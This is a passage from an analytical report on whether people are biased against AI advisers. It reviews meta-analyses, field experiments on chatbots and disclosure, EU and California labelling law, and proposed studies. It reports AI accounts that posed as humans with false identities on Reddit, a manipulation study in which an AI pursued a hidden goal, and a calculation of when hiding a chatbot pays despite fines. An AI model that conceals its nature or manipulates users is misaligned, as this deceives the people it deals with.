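People who know a subject well are often right to dismiss disagreement, and people also resist disagreement from human advisers. So only the extra resistance they show when the adviser is an AI would count as negative bias.

### Sceptics who receive harmful advice

Few studies measure how much each person dislikes AI and then give that person harmful advice. Musso and Kappes measured preference and trust but not the quality of the advice. Greubel's comparison shows how far misleading advice moved investors on average, and this average could hide large differences between them.

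Sceptics and other investors may have differed greatly in how much the misleading chatbot affected them. Without advice, 64% of investors chose well, and the chatbot lowered this by 29.3 points. If sceptics and others choose equally well on their own, this average drop could mean that everyone was moderately gullible, or that about half were completely immune and the chatbot misled nearly all the others who would have chosen well. Distrust would be excellent protection if the immune half were the people who distrusted AI, but it might be worthless if they were people who could calculate the fees.

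Shaw and Nave come closest to filling the gap, because they measured trust and controlled whether the answers were right. But their experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people with low trust in AI would rate it below an equally good human. A sceptic who follows fewer wrong answers may also follow fewer right ones, which would make her like User B in the first section rather than User C.

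## What the pooled studies show

A single experiment on advice or bargaining covers a few tasks and one group of people, so two experiments can disagree by chance or because their tasks differ. In a meta-analysis, researchers combine many experiments by converting each result into an effect size and averaging these, giving more weight to the more precise studies. In the figures below, a negative number means people rated or treated an AI worse than a human.

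An average is less informative when results differ widely between studies. If half of the studies found an effect of 0.4 in favour of AI and half found 0.4 in favour of humans, the average would be zero even though no study found zero. Researchers call these differences heterogeneity and often report it as I², the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. By convention, 25% is low, 50% moderate and 75% high. When I² is high, the average is a poor guide to how people will respond to any particular AI.

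### Liking, generosity and trust

Zhou and colleagues pooled 468 effect sizes from 146 studies that compared an AI partner with a human partner who performed equally well. In one study that met their criteria, people gave an impromptu speech and received feedback from a robot or a human. Both followed the same script, and the human practised matching the robot's pace. Zhou and her co-authors left out experiments in which people only rated a text, such as a poem with an AI label. They analysed 23 kinds of response separately, including these seven:

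| Response | Effect size (*g*) | 95% interval | Studies | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 | 22% |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 | 0% |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 | 78% |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 | 88% |
| Subjective trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 | 77% |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 61% |
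| Social alignment | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 | 33% |

Prosocial behaviour includes sharing money in a dictator game, in which one player alone decides the split. Moral engagement covers moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt. Subjective trust is the trust people report, and behavioural trust is taking a risk on a partner or relying on one. Social alignment includes taking a partner's advice, copying their movements and choosing how close to stand to them.

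If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person with a human partner would behave more generously than a random person with an AI partner about 68% of the time. For behavioural trust, the figure would be 51%, close to the 50% expected if the type of partner made no difference.

The intervals for the last three rows include zero, which could mean there is no difference or there are too few data to find one. Zhou and her co-authors used Bayes factors to distinguish between these possibilities. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that people respond differently to AI and that they don't. For behavioural trust, the data were about 13 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. For subjective trust, they were only about 3 times more likely, so people may well report slightly less trust in an AI.

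People rated AI partners as less competent than human partners, even though both performed equally well. They also shared less with AI partners, but relied on them about as much as on humans. These results support a bias in how people judge AI partners and how generously they treat them, but not a general bias in how much they rely on them.

The pooled data show a clear gap between how much people like AI agents or are generous to them and how much they rely on them. The gap between the trust people report and the trust they show in their behaviour is less clear. Subjective trust is only 0.09 lower than behavioural trust, and that difference is about as large as its standard error. The rows also draw on different sets of studies, so they can't show that the person who rates an AI lower is the same person who relies on it.

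Generosity also seems to depend on whether the partner can respond. In games where both players' choices affected the outcome, the gap was only −0.09, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.01. A player who would share little with an AI in a dictator game may still cooperate with it when doing so is in their own interest.

Some of the low regard may be a response to the AI's appearance rather than to the AI label. Zhou and her co-authors allowed the AI and the human to differ in appearance and voice. When their appearance matched, the gaps in likeability and perceived competence were no longer significant. Likeability also varied with the task. People liked AI partners less in games and when receiving a service, but not significantly less in lessons or conversations.

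### Intentions and actions

A larger meta-analysis of customers found a similar gap between opinions and behaviour. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies that compared human staff with robots, chatbots and algorithms. They report correlations (*r*), which convert to *d* as follows if the two groups are the same size:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

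| What researchers measured | *r* | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth of the agent | −0.227 | −0.47 |
| Competence of the agent | −0.135 | −0.27 |
| Appraisals of the agent, such as trust | −0.193 | −0.39 |
| Intentions towards the agent | −0.217 | −0.44 |
| Behaviour towards the agent, such as choosing it | −0.021 | −0.04 |
| Behaviour towards the firm, such as buying | −0.014 | −0.03 |

The gap between intentions and behaviour is notable because researchers often use intentions as a substitute for behaviour. However, only 92 of the 943 effect sizes concern behaviour. The 95% interval for behaviour towards the agent is about *d* = −0.23 to 0.15, so a small bias remains possible. Nearly all of that evidence also comes from studies of algorithms, which customers rated less harshly than robots overall. The focus on algorithms can't explain the whole gap, because intentions towards algorithms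 alone were clearly negative (*r* = −0.245).

Reported trust seems lower in the customer studies that Gelbrich and colleagues pooled than in those that Zhou and colleagues pooled. One likely reason is that Zhou's team required the AI and the human to perform equally well, while Gelbrich's team required only that studies compare the AI with a human agent. About 70% of the customer studies also used imagined scenarios, in which people have to guess how well a chatbot would do, much like Gallup's respondents. In Zhou's data, people rated AI partners worse on qualities such as rapport and empathy when they imagined the interaction, but not significantly worse when they took part in one.

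A meta-analysis by Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman seems to contradict both reviews. According to the American Marketing Association, people who had to decide whether to follow advice preferred human advice, while bystanders who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. The bias therefore appeared in these studies when people had to act, whereas in Gelbrich's data it nearly disappeared when researchers measured actions.

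The contradiction may come from what counts as a decision. The American Marketing Association gives the example of people who are more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommends it. Few experimenters can follow participants for months to see whether they keep to the plan, so in most such studies "adopting" one probably means saying they intend to follow it. Gelbrich's customers also had negative intentions. If most of Jin's decision-makers reported intentions, the reviews would largely agree.

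Preferring one adviser is also different from following an adviser less, as the investors in Musso and Kappes's study showed. This distinction doesn't explain everything, because Gelbrich's behavioural measures include choices.

Jin and colleagues found that people's preference for human advice was weaker when a decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. The American Marketing Association concludes that organisations should use human advisers where the stakes are high. That may please customers, but the finding concerns people's preferences and doesn't show whose advice is better.

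### Bad news from a machine

Unfavourable outcomes seem to reduce people's bias against AI. Gelbrich and colleagues found this effect for robots, chatbots and algorithms. For algorithms, the predicted gap, expressed as a correlation, shrank from an average of −0.137 to −0.013. Similarly, Zhou and her co-authors found that people were more satisfied with an AI than with a human when the two sides had opposing goals, but found no significant difference in cooperative tasks.

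A bank could have its staff phone customers whose loans it has approved and let a program send the refusals. The staff would get the extra warmth that people feel towards humans, and the bank would lose little goodwill by using the program, because people mind a machine's refusal about as much as a person's. Customers lose nothing by this if the refusals are fair, but if they are unfair, the arrangement could make customers less likely to complain. People also assign less responsibility to an AI than to a human (*g* = −0.51), though the difference was significant only in studies with imagined interactions.

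### Tasks on which people prefer AI

People prefer AI for some tasks and avoid it for others, and the average response combines the two. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to predict which tasks produce which response, using 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies include Dietvorst's on algorithm aversion and Logg's on algorithm appreciation.

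Coders rated 93 kinds of decision on whether AI seemed more capable than humans and whether the person affected seemed to need personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and the decision seemed impersonal (*d* = 0.27), and preferred humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people prefer AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they prefer humans.

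The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate averages for the four combinations. Without eight outliers, they are:

| | Impersonal decision | Personal decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

On average, people were about equally averse to AI when it seemed less capable, when the decision was personal, and when both were true. Either objection alone seems to be enough to make people avoid AI, and a second adds little. When the researchers sorted decisions by how emotional they were instead of how personal, only AI's apparent capability made a clear difference.

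Most of this aversion isn't evidence of bias, because preferring a human to a less capable AI is sensible. The only evidence of bias comes from personal decisions where AI seems more capable than a human, and the average for those decisions is based on just 27 effect sizes from 14 samples. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes patients who prefer a doctor to an AI that identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they feel that a doctor would understand their circumstances. A patient with an unusual medical history might be right about that if the AI is given only a photograph of her skin.

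The ratings came from coders, not the original participants, and nobody randomly assigned how capable the AI seemed. Decisions that need personal treatment may differ from others in many ways, such as their stakes. The results also varied widely within each combination. Even for impersonal decisions where AI seemed more capable, the spread implies that about one in five further studies would find a preference for humans.

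Among their secondary findings, Qin and colleagues reported that people favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour, and favoured robots more than algorithms. Gelbrich and colleagues found the reverse on both counts, so the claim that people behave better towards AI than they talk about it doesn't hold in every set of studies. The results may differ because "attitude" means different things in the two reviews. Many of the studies in Qin's review concern whether a decision was fair or a news story credible, whereas Gelbrich's measures include warmth and humanlikeness, on which machines do worst, and robots worst of all. Neither review tested this explanation.

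### News with an AI label

Readers of AI-labelled news are bystanders in Jin's sense, since they judge a text without having to act on it. Licenji and Hoxha (2026) reviewed 47 studies of how these readers respond in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*. Most comparisons found no difference in credibility or trust between news attributed to AI and news attributed to a human. Where a difference appeared, it usually depended on factors such as the topic, the outlet or how much the reader already trusted the news.

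Licenji and Hoxha separate authorship (who appears to have produced the story) from disclosure (whether a label or statement tells readers that AI was involved). Researchers often confuse the two. Only 10 of the studies tested disclosure, again with mostly null or conditional results. Readers seemed more sceptical when the wording implied full automation and mentioned no human oversight. This fits Altay and Gilardi's explanation that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that an AI made up the whole story.

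The review describes and counts results without averaging them, so it can't rule out a small penalty. If an AI label lowered credibility by 0.2 standard deviations and every study compared two groups of 100 people, only about three in ten studies would detect a significant effect. A reviewer who counted results would then report that most studies found no significant effect. Licenji also did the screening and coding alone, which makes errors harder to catch.

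Even so, the contrast with creative writing is probably real. Raj and his co-authors found a fairly consistent penalty for poems and stories, where readers may value human authorship for its own sake. A reader who wants a football score has less reason to care who wrote it. If any of the news or bystander studies compared texts by different authors instead of changing only the label, better writing by the AI could also have hidden a penalty for the AI label.

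### Older machines and single meetings

All the meta-analyses with numerical results rely mainly on technology from before today's chatbots. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024 and found none on generative AI that met their criteria. Most of the AI partners in the studies they included ran on fixed rules or older machine learning, or had a hidden human operator. Gelbrich and colleagues stopped searching in June 2023, and the articles that Qin and colleagues included date from 2022 or earlier.

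The bias may have shrunk since then. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments and found an average of −0.21, but the effect approached zero in recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. Gelbrich and colleagues also found that responses to chatbots and algorithms, though not robots, improved over time. Attitudes in American opinion polls became more negative after 2021. These trends could both be true if people have grown used to the tools but worry more about what AI will do to society.

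People may not become more generous toward AI as it improves. Zhou and her co-authors expect better AI to narrow the gap in how people perceive it, but not necessarily the gap in moral concern, which may depend on whether people think an AI's interests matter. The recent bargaining games are consistent with this, since people gave a smaller share to players labelled AI even though those players were human.

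Zhou's review also had no preregistered plan, and the team chose its response categories after seeing what the studies had measured, though before running any meta-analysis. Different categories could change the results. Advice taking, for instance, is only part of the social alignment category, so pooling it with measures of movement and distance could hide a modest bias against AI advice.

The near-zero average for behavioural trust could also come from opposite effects cancelling out. People may rely on an AI more than a human for calculations and less for moral choices. Zhou and her co-authors found little that reliably explained the variation. The average also combines reliance on good and bad advice, so it can't distinguish people like User B in the first section from people like User C.

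Most of the studies that Zhou's team pooled covered a single interaction in a laboratory or online, so they can't show how much someone relies on a chatbot after using it every day for a year.

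## Evidence from deployed systems

Sales calls and job interviews are brief, like laboratory encounters, but the people in them usually have more at stake. In field experiments, researchers vary whether a person or an AI deals with real customers, applicants or readers, and sometimes what these people learn about it. The results help show how much a bias against AI costs a company, and so how much the company could gain by hiding its AI.

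### Sales calls

The largest loss from disclosure comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), an experiment that predates today's chatbots. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly scripted sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. Some of the chatbots identified themselves as machines before the conversation began.

Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing it at the start cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%, which would put the chatbots' sales below those of inexperienced workers. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

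Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to a subjective prejudice against machines, since the chatbot had proved good at selling. Another possible reason is that some people buy because refusing a person is awkward, and few people mind refusing a machine. If so, customers might have regretted some of those purchases, but the purchase rate can't show this because it measures only what the company gained.

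The result fits the threshold model of social influence better than Computers Are Social Actors, because customers heard the same kind of call either way and the belief that a person was speaking accounted for most of the difference. But the result is a poor guide to how much a company would lose by disclosing a chatbot now, because the loss was smaller among customers with previous experience of AI, which many more people have today.

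### Investment advice at a savings bank

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested whether people follow an AI's advice more when a human contributes to it. In autumn 2021, they worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, using an AI model that predicted whether borrowers would repay personal loans. In the first stage, 27 bankers saw the model's risk ratings and then made their own recommendations.

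In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, before and after receiving advice. A lottery determined who was paid for one of these decisions. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers followed 79% of recommendations from the banker with the AI and 68% of those from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was 21 points for the riskier loans. For the safer ones, it was smaller and not statistically significant.

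Both sets of recommendations were right for seven of the ten loans, so the banker made the advice more persuasive but not more accurate. Yang and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 100 people, in which the advice and its stated accuracy were the same under both labels. They conclude that a banker's involvement makes people feel more comfortable with the advice, rather than leading them to expect better advice.

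Most of the advice was good, so following it raised payoffs. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45% higher with the banker and the AI together than with the AI alone. Average earnings probably rose by much less, because the estimate uses logarithms, which give great weight to avoiding a complete loss. Yang and colleagues also warn that the same trust could harm customers if the AI were unreliable.

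The third group shows what the bank might have gained by hiding the AI behind the banker. Customers who didn't know about the AI followed the advice about 5 percentage points more often than those who did. That difference is not statistically significant, but with so few customers, the true rate for those who didn't know could be anywhere from about 2 points below to 13 points above the rate for those who did.

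A bank may therefore have little need to conceal an AI if it can put a banker's name next to it. It could have a banker approve the AI's recommendations without reading them, then tell customers that a banker was involved, and they would trust a check that never took place.

### Job interviews

Job applicants in the Philippines showed much less resistance to an AI than the customers in Luo's study had. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications for customer service jobs into three groups. A human recruiter interviewed applicants in one group, a voice agent called Anna AI interviewed those in another, and the rest could choose between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whether to offer the job.

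| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Offers that applicants accepted | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Willingness to recommend the firm, out of 10 | 8.97 | 8.84 |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination | 3.3% | 6.0% |

The differences in accepted offers and willingness to recommend the firm are not significant. Applicants found the AI interviews less natural. About 5% of them ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical trouble. The AI group did better overall even with these applicants counted in its offer rate. In the 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

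Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Some of them also answered a survey about how AI would affect them at work. Of those who expected a positive effect, 77% had chosen the AI, compared with 65% of those who expected a negative one. Like the young Americans who use chatbots and expect harm from AI, these applicants seem to have separated their general worries about AI from this particular choice.

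The survey is weak evidence because only 14% of those invited completed it, and they did so after applying. The AI was also more convenient because it could interview people at any hour. When remote applicants did not choose in time, the AI phoned them and explained how it worked before asking which interviewer they wanted. Of the remote applicants who chose, 82% picked the AI, compared with 69% at the firm's recruitment sites, where a human recruiter asked the question.

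The experiment does not isolate the effect of a label, because the AI also interviewed differently. It covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for human recruiters. Applicants also had little need to trust the AI's judgement, since a person made the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

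### News stories

WVXU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* describes a 2025 trial in which Lynn Walsh of Trusting News, a non-profit that trains journalists, and Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota tested AI disclosures with readers. Ten newsrooms helped them write notices of a few sentences, which explained what the AI had done and that a human had been involved. The newsrooms put these notices in stories for which journalists had used AI, and invited readers to comment.

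After seeing a notice that AI was used in a news story, 42% of respondents said they were less likely to trust the story, 30% said they were more likely to, and 28% said neither. In an earlier survey, 94% of news consumers said they wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. These findings are consistent, because people can want to know about AI use and still trust a story less once they know.

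These are readers' own reports of how a notice affected them. Walsh and Toff did not compare them with readers who saw the same stories without the notice, so they could not measure its effect. Some readers may also have used the question to object to AI in newsrooms, which 30% said they opposed under any circumstances. If the same readers answered both questions, at least 12% of them accepted some use of AI in newsrooms and still trusted the story less.

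Walsh says distrust declined when notices were more specific about how and why journalists had used AI. This fits the laboratory evidence that readers assume the worst about a vague "AI-generated" label.

### What an operator gains by hiding an AI

An operator that would lose trust or sales by disclosing its AI has a reason to hide it. Temple University's Fox School states this commercial lesson from Luo's experiment in the title *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*.

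Suppose an operator earns *V* from an undisclosed AI and would lose a share *d* of that by disclosing it. If the chance of exposure is *q* and exposure costs *F*, hiding the AI pays on average when

*dV* > *qF*

Suppose a telesales company earns €1 million a year from an undisclosed chatbot. If disclosure would cost it 80% of that, as in Luo's experiment, it gains €800,000 by not disclosing. If exposure would cost it €2 million, hiding the chatbot is profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is above 40%. The recruitment firm in the Philippines had no such reason to hide its AI, because its *d* was close to zero or even negative.

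The incentive to hide that an agent is an AI probably depends on whether people want the conversation. Someone who gets an unexpected sales call is looking for a reason to end it, and learning that the caller is an AI provides one, whereas a job applicant wants the interview to succeed. Jabarian and Henkel also cite Choi and co-workers, who found AI agents less effective than people in debt collection calls, which few people welcome either. If this explanation is right, disclosure hurts operators most when they want something that the other person is reluctant to give, which is also when that person most needs to know.

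### Two cases of concealment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point to anyone who changes their mind. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025. Protests followed, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. They had reported in a draft that the AI's comments changed people's minds at least three times as often as comments by humans.

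The researchers had no comparison group that knew the comments came from an AI, so it is unknown how much a bias against AI would have reduced their influence. It would probably have done little to weaken the arguments, since Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label barely affects how persuasive an argument is. But the accounts also used false identities. A program cannot have survived a rape, so a reader would be right to dismiss such a story after learning that an AI wrote it. The accounts also had to hide that they were run by an AI because moderators would otherwise have removed them.

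In February 2025, criminals who had apparently used AI to clone the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, phoned wealthy Italians and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, transferred nearly €1 million, which the police later traced and froze.

Bias against AI played no part in that fraud, since Moratti would also have refused to pay a human impressionist who admitted to being one. The criminals had to hide the AI because they were pretending to be a particular person. Luo's chatbot, by contrast, told customers nothing false about the product, and it had to be concealed only because people buy less when they know the seller is a machine.

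### The law in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The law firm COBALT says an amendment that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act but left this date unchanged. Providers of existing systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

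The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. Their reasons for the rule include avoiding over-reliance and helping people calibrate their trust. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. This rules out one remedy from Luo's experiment, in which the chatbot lost fewer sales if it identified itself as an AI later in the call.

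The letting agency's "Emma" would have to identify itself as an AI to tenants in the EU, unless this was already obvious to a reasonably observant person. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the program an "assistant". The requirement also covers bots on social networks.

The guidelines are stricter for AI agents that negotiate, make bookings or buy things. Such an agent should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The second disclosure helps more with misaligned trust, because it gives the user a clue about the agent's aims. But it may not change what users do. The investors in Greubel's study followed the chatbot about as much when they knew the bank could profit from their choice as when they did not.

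The rule still lets companies conceal some use of AI. It does not cover employees who use AI to help write replies to customers, or who properly review an AI's replies and send them personally. The Commission says the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether an employee reviewed a reply carefully or just clicked to approve it. The savings bank's experience suggests companies have a reason to prefer quick approval, because a person's involvement increases trust even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

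Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower. If the telesales company in the example has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000. That is less than the €800,000 it gains each year by hiding its chatbot, so even a certain fine might not deter it unless it also lost customers. A large company with the same gain would face a maximum fine of at least €15 million, and about a 5% chance of paying that much would cancel the gain.

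California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. The law covers only intentional deception, so it would be difficult to use against a company that just didn't label its chatbot's messages. Most of the discussions on r/changemyview also had nothing to do with sales or elections.

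A second California law, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. If a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must clearly state that it is an AI. The operator must also give users it knows are children a reminder at least every three hours. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not have helped the tenant with the missing deposit.

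### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies also set rules for their own models. Anthropic's published constitution asks its Claude models to be honest. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its more specific rule that Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even when it is playing another AI character. The word "sincerely" allows for fiction, such as when a user asks Claude to play a detective and then asks the detective whether he is human.

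OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists honesty and transparency among the document's five values, and reports that models should be open about what they do and do not know. Such a general value suggests that a model should admit to being an AI, but less definitely than a ban on denying it would. OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully follow the new document.

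A rule about answering questions protects only people who ask. Most probably wouldn't think to, since Zhu and Molnar found little suspicion of unlabelled messages. These rules also bind only the companies that adopt them, so a fraudster can use a voice-cloning program or a model from elsewhere.

### The case for disclosure and its cost

The main objection to labels is that they may reduce trust in sound content as well as bad content. Journalists had checked the stories in the Trusting News trial, so readers who trusted a story less because of a notice may have been mistaken. In the laboratory experiment with Chinese health posts, a label also made true posts less credible.

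Suppose customers receive advice like the bank's, where seven recommendations in ten were right, and a label makes them 10 percentage points less likely to follow any recommendation, good or bad. For every 100 recommendations, they would miss seven good ones and avoid three bad ones. They would be worse off unless following a bad recommendation loses them more than about 2.3 times what following a good one gains.

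This calculation would justify hiding an AI only if someone could know in advance that its advice was good. Operators of bad systems have at least as much reason to hide them and would also claim that the advice was good. A rule that made disclosure optional for good systems would therefore be hard to enforce. Walsh was disappointed by her own results but still says that newsrooms should always disclose their use of AI.

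Accuracy is not the only reason people may want to know whether they are talking to an AI. A widow who talks to a "bereavement counsellor" every evening might be upset to learn that it is a program, even if all its advice has been good. If she finds out by accident, she may also stop trusting the honest human counsellors on the same service.

European law does not require a label on every use of AI, which reduces the harm that labels do to some sound content. A text on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Most of the stories in the Trusting News trial would probably qualify. This exemption gives readers less information than Walsh recommends, but it also avoids putting them off an article because a reporter used AI to transcribe an interview.

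### Incidents are not rates

The known cases of concealment do not show how common it is, because successful concealment goes undetected. Moderators of r/changemyview learned about the AI accounts because the researchers told them, which a company promoting its products would have no reason to do. Publicity about a few dramatic cases could also lead people to overestimate how common hidden AI is. Nobody knows the total number of conversations, so the known cases cannot be converted into a rate.

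Field experiments have proper comparison groups, but they seldom record what people thought of AI beforehand. Yang and colleagues asked customers about their age and willingness to take risks. Luo and colleagues considered previous experience with AI, which may lead someone to dislike AI but is not itself an opinion of it. The purchase rate may have fallen because nearly everyone became a little more reluctant, or because most people were hostile to AI and refused to buy while the rest bought as usual.

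These experiments also don't show whether sceptics are safer when they don't know they are talking to an AI. A customer who distrusts machines has no reason to apply that distrust to a caller she believes is human. She might still resist if she is wary of all salespeople, but then that wariness protects her, rather than her opinion of AI.

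## Studies that would measure the risk

The claim to test is that people with a stronger negative bias toward AI are more likely to be harmed by an AI that acts against them. The opposite is just as plausible, because someone who discounts everything an AI recommends also discounts its bad advice. A customer who dislikes machines may lose less to a dishonest AI than a trusting customer does, or may only feel safer. To find out, researchers have to measure participants' bias, give them bad advice from an AI and record what they lose.

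Both claims predict a slope. If everyone in a study gets harmful advice from an openly identified AI, then on average

money lost = *a* + *k* × bias

A positive *k* means that biased people lose more, and a negative *k* means they lose less. A *k* that doesn't differ significantly from zero doesn't show that there is no link, because a small study would often get that result even if a link existed. Researchers should decide beforehand which links are too weak to matter, such as correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, where bias accounts for less than 1% of the variation in losses. They can then conclude there is no meaningful link if the whole confidence interval falls inside that range.

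The slope for harmful advice also needs to be read alongside the slope for good advice.

| Loss from harmful AI advice, as bias rises | Gain from good AI advice, as bias rises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | Biased people are better at rejecting bad advice |
| Falls | Falls | Biased people follow less of everything, like User B |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Bias and harm are unrelated |
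| Rises | Any result | Biased people are easier to exploit |

Some people are wary of every adviser, so these conclusions are specific to AI only if the pattern differs when the same advice comes from a person.

### Study 1: measure bias first, give advice weeks later

About 4,200 adults from two countries rate 20 short pieces of advice on everyday problems. A computer randomly labels half the pieces as written by a person and half as written by an AI. Each participant's bias score is their average rating for advice labeled human minus their average for advice labeled AI. Participants also fill in an attitude scale, which measures their opinion of AI but not whether they treat AI and people unequally.

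Four weeks later, participants make 40 choices between two savings plans, one of which is provably better, as in Greubel's experiment. For each choice, they pick a plan, see a recommendation and pick again. The experimenters tell half of the participants that every recommendation comes from an AI, and the other half that it comes from a person. Each recommendation is randomly assigned to be good or harmful. Participants learn the right answers only at the end, and one randomly chosen decision determines their bonus.

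The delay matters because a question about trust in AI could put people on their guard, or make them want to act consistently with their answer. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants reported their general trust in AI in the same session, shortly before an AI tried to change their views. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran nine studies at Google with 10,101 people, in which an AI pursued a hidden goal. They asked about trust only after the conversation, which could have changed people's trust. *AI Watchdog* (2026) shows that researchers can, in one study, measure attitudes on a 12-item scale and record whether people comply with an AI's steering.

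The two outcomes are money lost and discrimination, which is the rate of switching to good advice minus the rate of switching to harmful advice. Discrimination should count only the choices where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. Suppose a participant gets 20 good and 20 harmful recommendations, and her first answers are right 60% of the time in each set. She starts out wrong on 8 of the choices with good advice and switches on 6 of them (75%). She starts out right on 12 of the choices with harmful advice and switches on 5 of them (42%). Her discrimination is 33 percentage points.

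If the researchers looked only at her final answers, they would find that she matched 90% of the good advice and 65% of the bad,

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. About half used this kind of scoring, which requires recording each person's answer before they see the AI's advice. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so many could not have shown whether people were judging the advice better or just being more cautious about all of it.

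Study 1 mainly compares the slope *k* under the AI label with the slope under the human label. Researchers can't assign bias at random, which is the study's main weakness. Biased people might lose less because they are better at arithmetic or because they enjoy thinking things through. Their first answers would reveal their arithmetic skill but might not show how much they enjoy thinking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder for an AI to persuade, while self-rated experts on the subject were not. Study 1 should therefore measure enjoyment of thinking too.

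### Study 2: a reliable partner that turns

In this study, 2,104 people play 40 rounds of a trust game with a single partner, labelled as a human or an AI. Each stake triples, and the partner returns half of the total. For half of the participants under each label, the partner starts keeping everything at a random point between rounds 15 and 25. For the rest, the partner continues to return half, which shows how many people would have stopped investing anyway.

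The outcome is how many rounds people keep investing after the partner stops returning the money, and the main comparison is between the two labels. The learning model from the theory section shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a player thinks the partner has a 90% chance of returning the money and stops investing when this estimate falls below two thirds. The player stops after two betrayals if each one cuts the estimate by 20%, and after six if each one cuts it by 5%. In rounds when a player doesn't invest, the screen should still show what the partner would have returned, so that the player keeps learning.

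Existing studies have used parts of this design. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* crossed bot and human labels with several partner strategies, including always cooperating and always defecting, but each partner kept to one strategy. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot teammate in a firefighting game refused to help for 30 seconds halfway through. The researchers asked players about their trust when the robot refused and each time a fire went out. They did not test whether players would forgive a human teammate sooner.

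Repeated questions about trust may make players more watchful, so only half of the players in Study 2 should get them. Everyone takes the bias test weeks earlier, as in Study 1.

The study's main weakness is that a partner who suddenly keeps everything is easy to catch. A later version could test a more careful cheat, who returns 2% less each round than in the round before. It would take 21 rounds for an investor to get back less than she put in, and no single round would look like a betrayal.

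### Study 3: true and false labels

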